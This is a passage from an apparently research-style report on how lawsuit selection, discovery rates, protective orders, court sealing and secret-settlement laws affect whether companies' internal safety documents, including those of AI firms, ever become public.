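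The evidence for this is fairly thin. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Kessler and co-authors in which plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower when defendants had more to lose, a result of borderline statistical significance. Plaintiffs also tend to lose malpractice trials, and doctors' concern for their reputations is a plausible reason. But doctors usually know more than patients about what went wrong, which would produce the same low win rate.

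This part of the theory doesn't fully account for embarrassing documents, because a memo shown in open court can hurt a company even if it wins. If every company faced the same harm from exposure, the harm would act like a larger legal bill, making trials rarer without favoring either side. If companies with damaging files have more to fear, companies with clean files should be overrepresented in the trials that remain.

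### What the court data show

Researchers can test for selection directly only if they can see inside settled cases, and they rarely can. Klerman and Lee consider David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice claims perhaps the best test. Studdert and Mello had experts read the files of both settled and litigated claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Defendants tended to settle the claims they were more likely to lose. Only 10 percent of claims involving an error ended in a trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one.

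In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private criminal prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th-Century Disputes for Litigation*, used these verdicts to compare settled and litigated cases. Juries found defendants guilty in 82 percent of cases in one group and 37 percent in the other, but later accounts conflict about which was which. Klerman and Lee's review gives the higher figure for litigated cases, while a 2017 draft by Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland reports that strong cases were more likely to settle. The records are good evidence that settled and litigated cases can differ greatly, but not of the direction of the difference.

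Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, tested the model in Taiwan, where few cases settle and there is no American-style discovery. Of the 476,709 civil cases they analyzed, 24 percent settled. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in roughly 85 percent of the rest, partly because so many were routine debt collection suits. They then grouped the cases by court, procedure and subject to see whether groups with more settlements had win rates closer to 50 percent. A settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate about 2 points closer to 50 percent, or about 1 point closer excluding debt cases. They found no such pattern among suits for more than $75,000.

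In the draft, Chang and Hubbard called this "strongly suggestive evidence" for Priest and Klein. In the revised paper, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (2018), they reported "at best weak support" for the 50 percent prediction and much stronger support for the older rule that compares the gap in the parties' estimates with legal costs. In the draft, for example, suits over larger sums were less likely to settle than smaller suits under the same procedure, where legal costs were similar.

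The evidence most at odds with selection comes from New York. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the winnings must file a closing statement when a case ends, even if nobody filed suit. These forms record what the defendant paid and are normally confidential. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 292,689 of them from 2004 to 2013, obtained with a judge's permission. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average result in cases decided by a court was $92,534, counting plaintiffs' losses as zero.

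The median settlement was $12,000, while the median plaintiff in a decided case got nothing, because plaintiffs won only 29 percent of the time. Those who won received $315,187 on average, which brought the average for all decided cases close to the average settlement.

Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, suggest that selection may have been small or absent. If defendants usually knew more than plaintiffs and settled the strong claims, settlements should have been larger on average than judgments. But they also show that more flexible versions of all the standard models fit the data. For example, defendants may have known more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, and the two biases canceled out. The close match between the average settlement and the average judgment may also be partly luck, since a few enormous awards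 strongly affect both averages. A rough calculation from the spread of payments in the 2017 draft suggests the true averages could differ by about $20,000 in either direction.

The New York and malpractice results can both be right, because the first compares amounts of money and the second compares the strength of the claims. Neither closely resembles a suit over a technology company's internal research. Most of the New York claims were for small sums, and probably few depended on a corporate memo. The malpractice study is closer because its experts looked for evidence of fault in the files, roughly as a plaintiff's lawyer does in discovery.

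### From verdicts to documents

None of these studies counted damaging documents, but selection could distort such a count. Suppose the company's files are damaging in 20 of 100 disputes over similar products.

In one scenario, companies know what their files contain and choose which cases to settle accordingly. They settle early 80 percent of the 20 disputes that involve damaging documents and 40 percent of the 80 that don't. Damaging documents therefore appear in 4 of the 52 cases that continue, or about 8 percent.

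Plaintiffs' lawyers could also select which cases continue. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has to pay for experts and months of document review before earning anything. It makes sense to spend that money on a case with a whistleblower or a leaked memo, and to drop the others or settle them cheaply. If 20 of 100 disputes involve damaging documents, and 30 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest end early, then 14 of the 38 continuing cases, or 37 percent, involve damaging documents.

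| Who selects | Damaging cases that continue | Other cases that continue | Damaging share of continuing cases | Damaging share of cases that end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies settle the damaging cases | 4 | 48 | 8% | 33% |
| Lawyers pursue the damaging cases | 14 | 24 | 37% | 10% |

The true share is 20 percent in both rows. Someone who treated the continuing cases as typical would put the share of bad files at less than half that figure in the first scenario and nearly twice that figure in the second. This error arises because one kind of dispute is more likely to continue than the other. A high settlement rate alone wouldn't cause it. If companies settled 99 percent of both kinds, the few that continued would still be representative on average.

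An outsider usually has to estimate the true rate from the cases that continued. Finding damaging documents in 4 of 52 such cases would imply a true rate of 20 percent if the companies were selecting cases as in the first row, but only about 3 percent if the lawyers were selecting them as in the second.

Applying the malpractice figures to the same 100 disputes gives a result close to the first row. If 10 percent of the disputes with damaging files and 23 percent of the others went to trial, about 10 percent of the trials would involve damaging files. However, many of those malpractice claims may have settled after the patient's lawyers had seen the medical records, so the figures may be a poor guide to settlements before document production.

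Both kinds of selection can happen at once. Companies may settle some of the worst cases while lawyers abandon the weakest, and the net effect could be in either direction. Lawyers also file only a few documents in each continuing case, and they naturally choose the most damaging. The public could therefore see too few of the companies with bad files, and an unusually bad selection of pages from the companies it does see.

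### How to tell which bias is larger

The most direct evidence would be an audit like the malpractice study. Reviewers would read company files from a random sample of disputes without knowing which had settled early and which had continued. The sample wouldn't have to be very large, because among 30 disputes that settled early, about 10 would have damaging files in the first scenario and about 3 in the second. The obstacle is access, because a company that paid to keep its files closed has no reason to open them to researchers.

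A judge who postpones discovery gives companies more time to settle before producing any documents. Where courts assign judges at random, researchers could compare the documents that emerge when discovery starts early and when it starts late. If damaging documents appeared in a larger share of the cases where companies produced documents under early discovery, companies were probably using the extra time under late discovery to settle the worst cases. If they appeared in a smaller share, the lawyers' selection probably had the stronger effect.

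When a whistleblower or a regulator exposes a company's internal research, anyone can look up how earlier suits over the same product ended. A long run of early settlements would suggest that the company had been paying to avoid disclosure. But this method misses every company whose files never came out, so it can't show how common the practice is.

Statistical corrections for selection are less promising. *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations* (Hylton and Kim, 2023) uses only appeal court opinions to estimate the effect of selection, with the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion as stand-ins for legal costs. The method assumes that cases continue because both sides are too optimistic and that neither has an informational advantage, but in a dispute over unseen documents the company nearly always has one.

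Until somebody does this work, a lack of revelations is weak evidence that companies have nothing to hide. Suppose ten companies each face one suit, all ten have damaging files, and half of the suits that continue make those files public. If companies settle 80 percent of such suits early, each suit has a 10 percent chance of producing a revelation, and the chance that none of the ten does is 35 percent. If only 30 percent end early, the chance of no revelations falls to about 1 percent. An outsider who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell whether a lack of revelations means anything. The outsider would have much better evidence that a company's files were harmless if the plaintiff's lawyers had read them, had to defeat a motion for summary judgment, and still found nothing damaging to file.

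## Court statistics on how many suits reach document production

Published court statistics don't directly show how many suits settle before a company hands over its documents. Docket studies record how suits end, and surveys of lawyers cover what discovery took place. Combining the two gives a rough estimate for ordinary federal suits and a much weaker one for suits about AI.

### How many suits settle

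Lawyers often say that 95 percent of civil cases settle. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) traces this figure to early studies that, like Priest and Klein, treated every suit that did not go to trial as settled.

Alexander and colleagues based their own count on docket sheets, the running lists of filings and rulings that courts keep for each case. They started with every civil case filed in the 94 federal district courts in 2016 and 2017. They dropped cases that were still open, every multidistrict litigation (MDL) case they could identify, and types of case where settlement has little meaning, such as Social Security appeals. That left 346,916 cases. A language model trained on 11 million docket entries labeled the events that ended all or part of each case.

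About 30 percent of the cases contained an explicit sign of agreement, such as a notice of settlement or a joint motion to dismiss. Another 26 percent contained only a voluntary dismissal, in which the plaintiff withdraws the suit, often without saying why, bringing the total to about 57 percent. A voluntary dismissal may be the only sign of a confidential settlement on the docket, but a plaintiff who runs out of money may also file one. The true settlement rate is therefore probably between 30 and 57 percent, although the researchers know that their method missed some settlements.

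Other studies report higher rates. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, examined about 3,300 cases from the federal courts in eastern Pennsylvania and northern Georgia and estimated an overall rate of 66.9 percent. They also showed that the rate depends on the purpose of the count. A count meant to measure plaintiffs' success should exclude cases the plaintiffs abandoned, while a count of disputes that ended without a final ruling should include them. Boyd and Hoffman (2013), in *Litigating Toward Settlement*, studied 585 federal suits to make a company's owners pay its debts and found that 77 percent settled. At the low end, Gillian Hadfield found a rate of 40.5 percent, counting settlements and agreed judgments together.

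Much of this variation comes from the mix of cases. In Hawaii, 84 percent of tort cases settled, compared with 20 percent of foreclosures. Among the federal cases that ended in a single way, Alexander and colleagues found that 75 to 80 percent of copyright suits ended by agreement or voluntary dismissal, compared with about 15 percent or fewer of suits over prison conditions. The rate also ranged from 77 percent in southern West Virginia to 27 percent in central Tennessee.

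The statistics also depend on which records researchers use. Many use the Federal Judicial Center's Integrated Database, which generally gives each case one code for how it ended. Clerks in each court choose the code, and the public guide doesn't explain how a settlement differs from a voluntary dismissal. A single code also can't show that a plaintiff settled with one defendant and lost to another. The courts' docket sheets contained almost 40,000 settlements and voluntary dismissals that the database had missed.

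### How many suits involve discovery

In 1978, the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, reported on 3,114 closed cases from six big-city districts. More than half had no recorded discovery requests, and fewer than 5 percent had more than ten. About a quarter of the exchanges between the parties were missing from the court files.

*Empirical Research on Civil Discovery* (McKenna and Wiggins, 1998) reviewed several studies of discovery. A 1988 study of 2,190 cases in four states found no formal discovery in 42 percent of them and a median of four requests in the rest. In Iowa's state courts, only 24 percent of 1,400 cases had any formal discovery. McKenna and Wiggins warn against comparing these rates directly, because some researchers counted nearly every case on the docket and others deliberately chose types of cases with a lot of discovery.

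The most useful survey is Lee and Willging's *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (2009), which covers federal cases that closed in the last quarter of 2008. Lee and Willging asked 5,685 lawyers about one particular case each, and 47 percent replied. Of those who replied, 86.3 percent reported at least one of twelve types of discovery. The survey's design followed an earlier one by Willging, Shapard and colleagues (1997), *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change*.

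That figure is much higher than the 1978 one, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Lee and Willging left out prisoners' suits, MDL cases and anything that ended within 60 days. They also counted informal exchanges and initial disclosures. In initial disclosures, each side identifies the material it plans to rely on, so a company has no reason to volunteer a damaging memo.

Requests for documents are a better measure. About 75 percent of lawyers reported one, and about 54 percent reported a deposition of a non-expert. These percentages appear to cover only cases with some discovery, because the figures for all twelve types of discovery add up to the survey's average of 5.1 types per such case. If so, about 65 of every 100 cases in the sample had a document request and 47 had a non-expert deposition.

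A request for documents doesn't mean that the company produced any, because the parties may have settled before the answer was due, or the company may have made the request itself. The survey's questions about electronic files come closer to measuring production. Among defendants' lawyers whose cases had some discovery, a third reported a request for electronic files, and in 87 percent of those cases the defendant was a producing party. That is about 24 of every 100 defendants' lawyers who replied. The figure leaves out companies that produced only paper, and it would probably be higher today, now that nearly all internal documents are electronic.

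These were mostly small cases. The median defendant spent $20,000 on the whole suit and had $200,000 at stake. A $5 million claim like the one in the chat-app example would have ranked in about the top 5 percent. Larger product suits probably involve more discovery if they last long enough, since the 1978 study found that product liability cases were among the most likely to have more than ten requests.

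The Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute tried to repeat the survey in 2019, but only 91 lawyers replied. In its report, *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019), the institute warns readers not to draw conclusions from so few responses. The best national figures are therefore still for cases that closed in 2008.

### When settlement comes

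Boyd and Hoffman found that filing a motion significantly speeds up settlement. A granted motion had a more immediate effect on timing than a denied one, and a plaintiff's victory had a stronger effect than a defendant's.

The Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System reported in 2009 that many cases settle shortly after a judge denies a motion to dismiss or a motion for summary judgment. A judge can deny a motion to dismiss before document production, but usually rules on summary judgment after it. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about disclosure from a count of settlements after denied motions unless the count separates the two types of motion.

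In the lawyers' survey, most respondents told Lee and Willging that discovery costs had no effect on the likelihood of settlement in the case they were describing. However, 58 percent of those who mainly represent defendants agreed that the cost of federal litigation had led at least one client to settle a case it would otherwise have fought. These findings can both be true, because one such client in a whole career was enough for a lawyer to agree.

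The survey also covered how each case ended, so anyone with the individual responses could count in an afternoon how many of the settled cases had no document request. That would be the closest thing to a national rate of early settlement.

### From 100 filed suits to document production

The table follows 100 ordinary federal suits against companies, excluding MDLs. It applies the survey's rates to the suits that remain at each stage and fills two gaps with assumptions.

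| Stage | Suits out of 100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff files in federal court | 100 | Starting point |
| Suit is still in that court after 60 days | 80 | Assumed |
| Some discovery takes place | 69 | Measured: 86.3% of the 80 |
| One side requests documents | 52 | Measured: about 75% of the 69 |
| Company hands over many internal documents | 35 | Assumed: two thirds of the 52 |
| Judge rules on summary judgment | 18 | Measured: about 26% of the 69 |
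| Trial | 1 or 2 | Measured, but the studies differ |

Of the 20 suits lost at the first step, about 7 are based on docket data, which show that courts transferred roughly that share of suits or sent them back to state court. Some of those suits probably had discovery elsewhere. The other 13 are a guess at how many suits end within 60 days. If 30 suits were lost at the first step instead of 20, the number with a document request would fall from 52 to about 46.

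The second assumption affects the figure more. If companies produced many internal documents in only a third of the suits with a request, the figure would be 17 instead of 35, and at nine tenths it would be 47. Applying the survey's figure for electronic files to the same 80 suits gives about 20, but that figure dates from 2008, and a company can produce a few electronic files without producing many internal documents.

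The summary judgment row is a rough proxy for the number of suits in which internal documents could become public. Some of those 18 motions depend on a contract or a deadline and involve no revealing exhibits, and lawyers can also file documents with other motions. At least 2,095 cases in the docket study, or 0.6 percent, had a trial. In the pool from which Lee and Willging drew their sample, 529 of 17,660 cases, or 3 percent, ended in trial, which is equivalent to about 2 of the 80.

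These figures are weak evidence about how often suits settle early. If 57 of the 100 suits end at least partly by agreement or voluntary dismissal, and 48 never reach a document request, the two groups could overlap by as few as 5 suits or as many as 48. If reaching a request had nothing to do with how a suit ended, the overlap would be about 27. The published data therefore can't show whether companies settle most suits before discovery or hardly any.

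The table also gives little information about the largest technology suits. Both main studies exclude MDLs, and a count of individual suits would include each plaintiff in an MDL as a separate case, even if the company produced its documents only once.

### What federal court opinions show about AI suits

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied judges' written opinions in federal suits involving AI. They searched GovInfo, the government's public archive, and as of April 25, 2026 had found 727 opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The number of AI opinions had more than doubled since 2023.

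The team developed its categories over five rounds, reading ten randomly chosen opinions in each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified the remaining opinions. To check its classifications, two people classified another 50 by hand. Agreement on the subject was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some of the published percentages are shares of all 559 opinions, while the headline figures are shares of 469. The smaller total appears to include only 127 of the 217 opinions about lawyers and litigants using AI in court, such as one about a plaintiff who used it to write a legal response. The last column of the table leaves out all 217 because they aren't about an AI product's effects.

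| Subject | Opinions | Share of 469 | Share of the 342 not about AI use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.8% | 5.3% |

Companies were the defendants in 77 percent of the 342 opinions and the plaintiffs in 40 percent. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 44 percent, including 37 opinions in class actions. Corporate plaintiffs mostly brought intellectual property claims. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another, often a competitor. In 29, people or companies whose work had gone into a system sued its owner.

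Injury suits are the most likely to bring out internal safety documents, but the harmful conduct category is small and mixed. It includes a case against a railroad accused of relying on AI to monitor its tracks, and a case in which a company said a customer had used its AI service without paying. A person affected by an AI system was suing the system's owner in only 15 of the 38 opinions.

In one of the study's examples, passengers allege that Uber's machine learning model rated a ride as high-risk for sexual assault, and that Uber neither reassigned the driver nor warned the passenger, who was then assaulted. It would have been very hard for a passenger to learn about the rating without access to Uber's records.

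Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, as it stood on March 16, 2026. The largest mismatch was in intellectual property, which made up 28.8 percent of the opinions, while the closest database category had two incidents, or 0.2 percent. Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26.4 percent of the incidents and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9 percent of the incidents but 4.7 percent of the opinions.

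This comparison is weaker than it looks because a single researcher matched the database's categories to the study's, and many don't correspond well. For example, a person hurt by a failing AI system might sue for negligence, which the study would classify as harmful conduct. The researchers also compared overall shares and did not trace whether individual incidents led to suits. Their results suggest that courts and the database attract different kinds of complaint, but don't show what fraction of AI incidents lead to a suit.

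Legal obstacles probably explain part of the difference. A near miss that injures nobody usually doesn't give anyone grounds to sue. Companies can also invoke arbitration clauses or Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from many claims over what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court used Section 230 to reject claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithm without deciding whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

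### Suits that leave no opinion

An opinion exists only if a judge decided something and wrote down the reasons. If a family sues a chatbot maker and settles in the fourth month, before the judge rules on anything, the suit is usually missing from data based on opinions. An opinion also doesn't mean that the company produced documents, because many judges write their first one about a motion to dismiss.

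Early settlement can therefore change the apparent mix of suits as well as their number. Suppose people file 100 injury suits and 100 copyright suits against AI companies, and each suit that continues produces one opinion. If 60 of the injury suits and 20 of the copyright suits settle before any ruling, the archive will hold 40 injury opinions and 80 copyright opinions. A reader would conclude that copyright suits were twice as common. Many AI products are also new, and their makers may have faced few injury suits by early 2026, which could help explain the small number of actual injury opinions.

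Injury suits may also be more likely than others to settle early. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, inferred that defendants have more at stake than plaintiffs in tort cases. If the same is true of AI companies in injury suits, they may try hardest to end those suits before a judge issues any written ruling.

The archive also contains no state court opinions, so it misses suits like the ones before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles. The search missed opinions that refer to an "algorithm" but never use the words "artificial intelligence." Because the study counted opinions rather than suits, a suit with five rulings could appear five times, and suits that settled early might not appear at all.

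Researchers could get a better count by listing every suit filed against AI developers over a set period, including those in state courts, and using docket sheets to record how and when each one ended. The dockets would usually show when the judge approved a protective order, which companies generally want before they hand over confidential files. Researchers would have to use that order as a proxy for document production, because parties no longer file most discovery with the court. A suit that ended without a protective order probably ended before the company produced much, though researchers couldn't tell from the docket whether the plaintiff gave up or took a payment and agreed to keep quiet.

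## Confidential settlements, sealed records and laws that restrict them

A company that pays to settle a lawsuit usually pays for confidentiality as well. That confidentiality may come from a clause in the settlement, a protective order that outlasts the case, or a judge's order sealing court filings. A law that weakens the settlement clause can leave the court orders in force, and courts can issue both kinds of order whether or not the case settles.

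### What the parties agree to

Few outsiders read confidential settlements. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004) describes important terms of about 230 that had ended up in court files. Generally, the defendant denied liability and promised to pay a sum of money, the plaintiff gave up the claim, and the agreement required confidentiality.

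Confidentiality clauses in settlements vary widely. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of them stop at least one side from revealing the amount, and some bind only the plaintiff. Many also forbid the plaintiff to discuss the facts of the dispute and set a penalty in advance for breaches. In one agreement, the penalty was $750,000 per breach. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing new.

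Some settlements also take away the plaintiff's evidence. Two women who settled with the television host Bill O'Reilly had to give him their recordings and diaries. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, could not keep a copy of her 1998 agreement with him. The accusers in those disputes held much of the evidence themselves. In a product suit, by contrast, the protective order usually already requires the return or destruction of the company's documents.

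Nobody knows how common confidentiality clauses are in settlements. One federal magistrate judge estimated that 85 to 90 percent of employment discrimination settlements were confidential. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge who had helped settle thousands of cases, wrote that many mass injury cases were almost impossible to settle without secrecy. Both judges were drawing on experience, and no researcher has been able to check their impressions against a random sample of agreements.

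### What the clause cannot block

A confidentiality clause is a private contract, so it generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Many, but not all, agreements state this exception. Courts are also generally unwilling to enforce a promise to hide a danger from the government. But a plaintiff who faces a $750,000 penalty may not want to risk speaking up, and a regulator that doesn't know about the plaintiff can't issue a subpoena.

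A protective order is harder to get around because a judge has issued it. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) describes a Mississippi lawyer, Philip Thomas, who sued Purdue Pharma over its painkiller OxyContin and received more than 250 boxes of company records. He asked to show 21 of the documents to the Food and Drug Administration. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed.

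Something similar happened with General Motors. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway. Through their lawsuit, her parents learned that some people at GM had long known about a faulty ignition switch, but a 2011 protective order that both sides had agreed to stopped them from telling anyone. GM recalled about 2.6 million vehicles in 2014. A former chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

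In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued guidance for judges on letting lawyers share safety records with the agency despite a protective order. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did the same, but as of 2019 the Food and Drug Administration had not. Such an exemption can lead to an investigation. In 2017 the highway agency opened one into Goodyear tires, partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records.

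### When a judge has to approve the deal

Most settlements don't need a judge's approval. The main exceptions are class actions, suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf, some federal government antitrust cases, and suits on behalf of children or others who can't legally decide for themselves. To get approval, the lawyers have to tell the judge the terms, usually by filing them, and the public can read the filed terms unless the judge seals them.

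Court approval of a settlement reveals much more about the money than about the product. The judge needs to know who will be paid, how much, and what the lawyers will take, but can decide whether those terms are fair without reading the company's internal files. If the family in the chat-app case sued on behalf of a teenager who was still a minor, a judge might have to approve the settlement in month 4, but the engineer's memo could still stay in the company's files.

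Settlements that need court approval can still be sealed. Of the sealed settlements that Reagan and colleagues found, 22 percent were in cases that typically require approval. More than half of those involved children or other people needing special protection, whose privacy is a good reason for some secrecy.

### What the plaintiff's lawyer can promise

The plaintiff's lawyer may worry a company more than the plaintiff does. After document production, the lawyer has read the company's files, knows which witnesses were evasive, and could find another client within a week. Rule 5.6(b) of the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which states use as a template for their own, bars lawyers from offering or accepting a settlement that restricts a lawyer's right to practice. The settlement therefore may not pay the lawyer to stay away from future cases against the company.

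If the chat-app family settled in month 20, its lawyer could therefore represent a second family. The lawyer still couldn't reveal the memo, but would have a very good idea of what to request. If the first family settled in month 4, the rule would help the second family much less, because the lawyer would know no more about the files than anyone else.

### Why so few settlements are sealed

Reagan and colleagues looked for sealed settlement agreements in 288,846 federal cases that ended in 2001 or 2002. They searched the docket sheets for the word "seal," discarded the cases where it clearly referred to something else, and read documents from the remaining 1,410. They found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 cases, or 0.44 percent of the total. The complaint was public in 97 percent of those 1,270 cases.

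This figure doesn't show that secret settlements are rare, as opponents of new secrecy rules have argued, because the study counted only agreements in court files. Parties usually don't file their agreements. They have little reason to unless they need a judge's approval or want the same judge to be able to enforce the agreement. In about 11 percent of the sealed cases, the agreement reached the court only because one side accused the other of breaking it.

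By a rough estimate, the study could have missed most confidential settlements. If 30 percent of the cases settled, the low end of the range that Alexander and colleagues found for later years, there were about 87,000 settlements. If half of those were confidential, the 1,270 sealed agreements would be about 3 percent of the confidential ones. The one-half figure is a guess, and a cautious one if the judges' impressions are right.

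In 2002, the federal court in South Carolina adopted a local rule that no settlement agreement filed with the court could be sealed. Newspapers treated the rule as the start of a national trend, but it had less effect than its supporters hoped because parties who wanted secrecy could choose not to file their agreements.

### How judges handle agreed protective orders

Endo's review of 100 agreed protective orders suggested that judges rarely refuse them. *Secrecy by Stipulation* tested this in more than 2.2 million federal cases filed from 2005 to 2012. The researchers searched nearly 80 million docket entries for the words "protective order," labeled 2,250 of the matches by hand, and trained software to classify the rest.

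Judges granted 95 to 97 percent of the joint requests, depending on the year. More than half of the judges who had considered at least 25 of them had never refused one. In a study from the early 1990s, judges openly rejected only about 1 percent of agreed requests for protective orders. Defenders of the system had long cited that study because judges denied 30 to 45 percent of all the requests in it, but most of those requests were contested.

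The rule requires good cause whether or not the parties agree, but federal appeals courts disagree about how closely a judge must check for it. The Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits require an independent review. The Ninth, which includes California, and the Eleventh essentially accept the parties' word. A Silicon Valley company sued in its home federal court is therefore in one of the easiest places to get an agreed order.

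By 2012, parties jointly requested a protective order in a little over 8 percent of cases in which the defendant had filed an answer. The earlier table estimates that companies hand over many internal documents in 35 of 100 ordinary suits. The 8 percent figure excludes cases where a company obtains a protective order over the plaintiff's objection or produces routine records without one. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that companies produce sensitive internal documents in well under 35 of 100 suits.

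The best argument for agreed orders is that they get companies to hand over documents faster. Reagan notes that parties are often more willing to produce documents when production doesn't make them public. A plaintiff's lawyer who insists on openness may spend months arguing over individual pages at the client's expense. Faster production helps the plaintiff, but the public benefits only if some of the documents later enter the court record unsealed.

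### How often judges seal the record

In the chat-app case, the judge refused to seal the memo after the family's lawyers filed it, which was unusual. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) studied sealing requests in more than 2 million federal cases and found that judges granted at least 90 percent of the requests. Dozens of experienced judges granted every request they received.

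The researchers read more than 600 sealing orders to test whether the high approval rate meant that lawyers ask for sealing only when they have a strong reason. Half of the orders did not mention the legal standard, and most of the rest used the wrong one, typically the easier "good cause" test for protective orders. Most of the orders sealed whole filings, although judges are supposed to black out only what needs protection. This is strong evidence that many judges don't examine the requests closely. It doesn't show how many of the documents should have been public, since a judge can give a poor reason for sealing a document that should be sealed.

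One reason for the pattern is that the opposing party neither objected nor expressly agreed in about three quarters of the requests. A plaintiff's lawyer who already has the document gains little by arguing for the public's right to read it.

In *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*, Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress that they and two colleagues had spent months reviewing 115 of the largest product liability MDLs of the previous 20 years, which covered nearly 250,000 cases. They looked for public passages that described the sealed material. According to Claims Journal (2019), they found sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115. In 85 percent of those cases, the judge gave no explanation for the secrecy.

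The reporters could flag a document only if public information gave some indication of its contents, so 55 may be too low. But "relevant to public health or safety" is a broad category, and the reporters couldn't read most of the documents they were classifying. The count is better evidence of how routinely judges seal such material than of how much harm the sealing caused.

Sealing can keep evidence from the public even when a case almost reaches trial, as in West Virginia's suit against Purdue. The state sued in 2001 over the marketing of OxyContin. Purdue produced thousands of pages, and the state's lawyers filed some of them to oppose a motion to end the case, under a seal both sides had agreed to. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury, and Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million.

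Stephens left the seal in place. He later told Reuters he had sealed the case "because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it." In 2016, the public learned what the records contained when the *Los Angeles Times* used copies to report that Purdue had sold the drug as a 12-hour painkiller while knowing it often wore off sooner. Until then, the public had learned little more from a settlement three years into the suit than it would have from one in the first month.

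Technology companies can also have evidence sealed. In the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, a court allowed the parties to seal evidence that Uber knew certain drivers were dangerous and let them keep driving. Some sealed records reached *The New York Times* anyway, and Uber asked the judge to investigate the leak.

Judges rule on summary judgment in about 18 of 100 ordinary suits, according to the estimate in the earlier table. If the company asked to seal its internal documents in all 18, and judges granted 90 percent of those requests, the documents would become public in only about 2. That number is too low, because companies don't always ask, and the 90 percent figure covers every kind of request, including those about medical records. Still, it suggests that sealing can hide nearly as much as settlement does.

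Reformers have recently concentrated on this stage. In a submission to the federal courts, Engstrom (2026) proposed a single national sealing standard that would write the presumption of public access into the rules. The researchers also want courts to award legal fees to outsiders who successfully challenge sealing, according to Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026). Their center at Stanford is hiring a lawyer to bring such challenges. This would provide someone to oppose sealing where there is now no one, but only for documents already filed in court.

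### Laws that protect disclosure

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 goes further than a sealing rule because it applies to private contracts. It voids any part of an agreement that has the "purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard" or information that could help people protect themselves from it. If a Florida family settled a claim over a dangerous product and promised not to discuss the danger, a court should refuse to enforce the promise.

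The law seems to have had little practical effect. A review for the Florida Senate found that people rarely invoked it, and even more rarely against private settlements. How far it applies in federal court, where most large product litigation takes place, is also unclear. In 1992, a federal judge ruled that it did not apply to a protective order in federal court. Engstrom and colleagues argue that it should still apply to settlement contracts, because state law governs those contracts.

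The Texas Supreme Court adopted Rule 76a the same year, by a vote of four to three. The rule presumes that the public may see settlements that probably affect general health or safety, even if the parties never filed them. It also covers some unfiled discovery on the same subjects, which makes it unusually broad. Arkansas, Washington and Louisiana passed narrower laws in the following years.

Congress has considered a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act many times since the 1990s without passing it. The 2011 version would have stopped federal courts from approving or enforcing settlement terms that restrict disclosure of health and safety information. It never reached a floor vote, and a 2017 version also stalled.

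More recent laws mostly cover workplace harassment and discrimination. By August 2024, sixteen states had restricted secret settlements of such claims. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) lists only California, Hawaii, Nevada and New Jersey as making the secrecy clause unenforceable in every covered case. Illinois, Maine, New Mexico, New York and Utah allow secrecy if the complainant prefers it, so an employer can make that preference a condition of payment. Arizona, Louisiana and Tennessee restrict secrecy only when the government is a party. None of these laws would help a family suing over a chat app.

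Laws like Florida's lift restrictions on what people may say about facts they know, so they are most useful to someone who has already seen the evidence. If the chat-app family settled in month 4, it could describe what happened to its child, which was already in the complaint, but not a memo it had never read. Even the Texas rule opens to the public only material that has already been obtained in discovery.

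### Does secrecy help plaintiffs settle?

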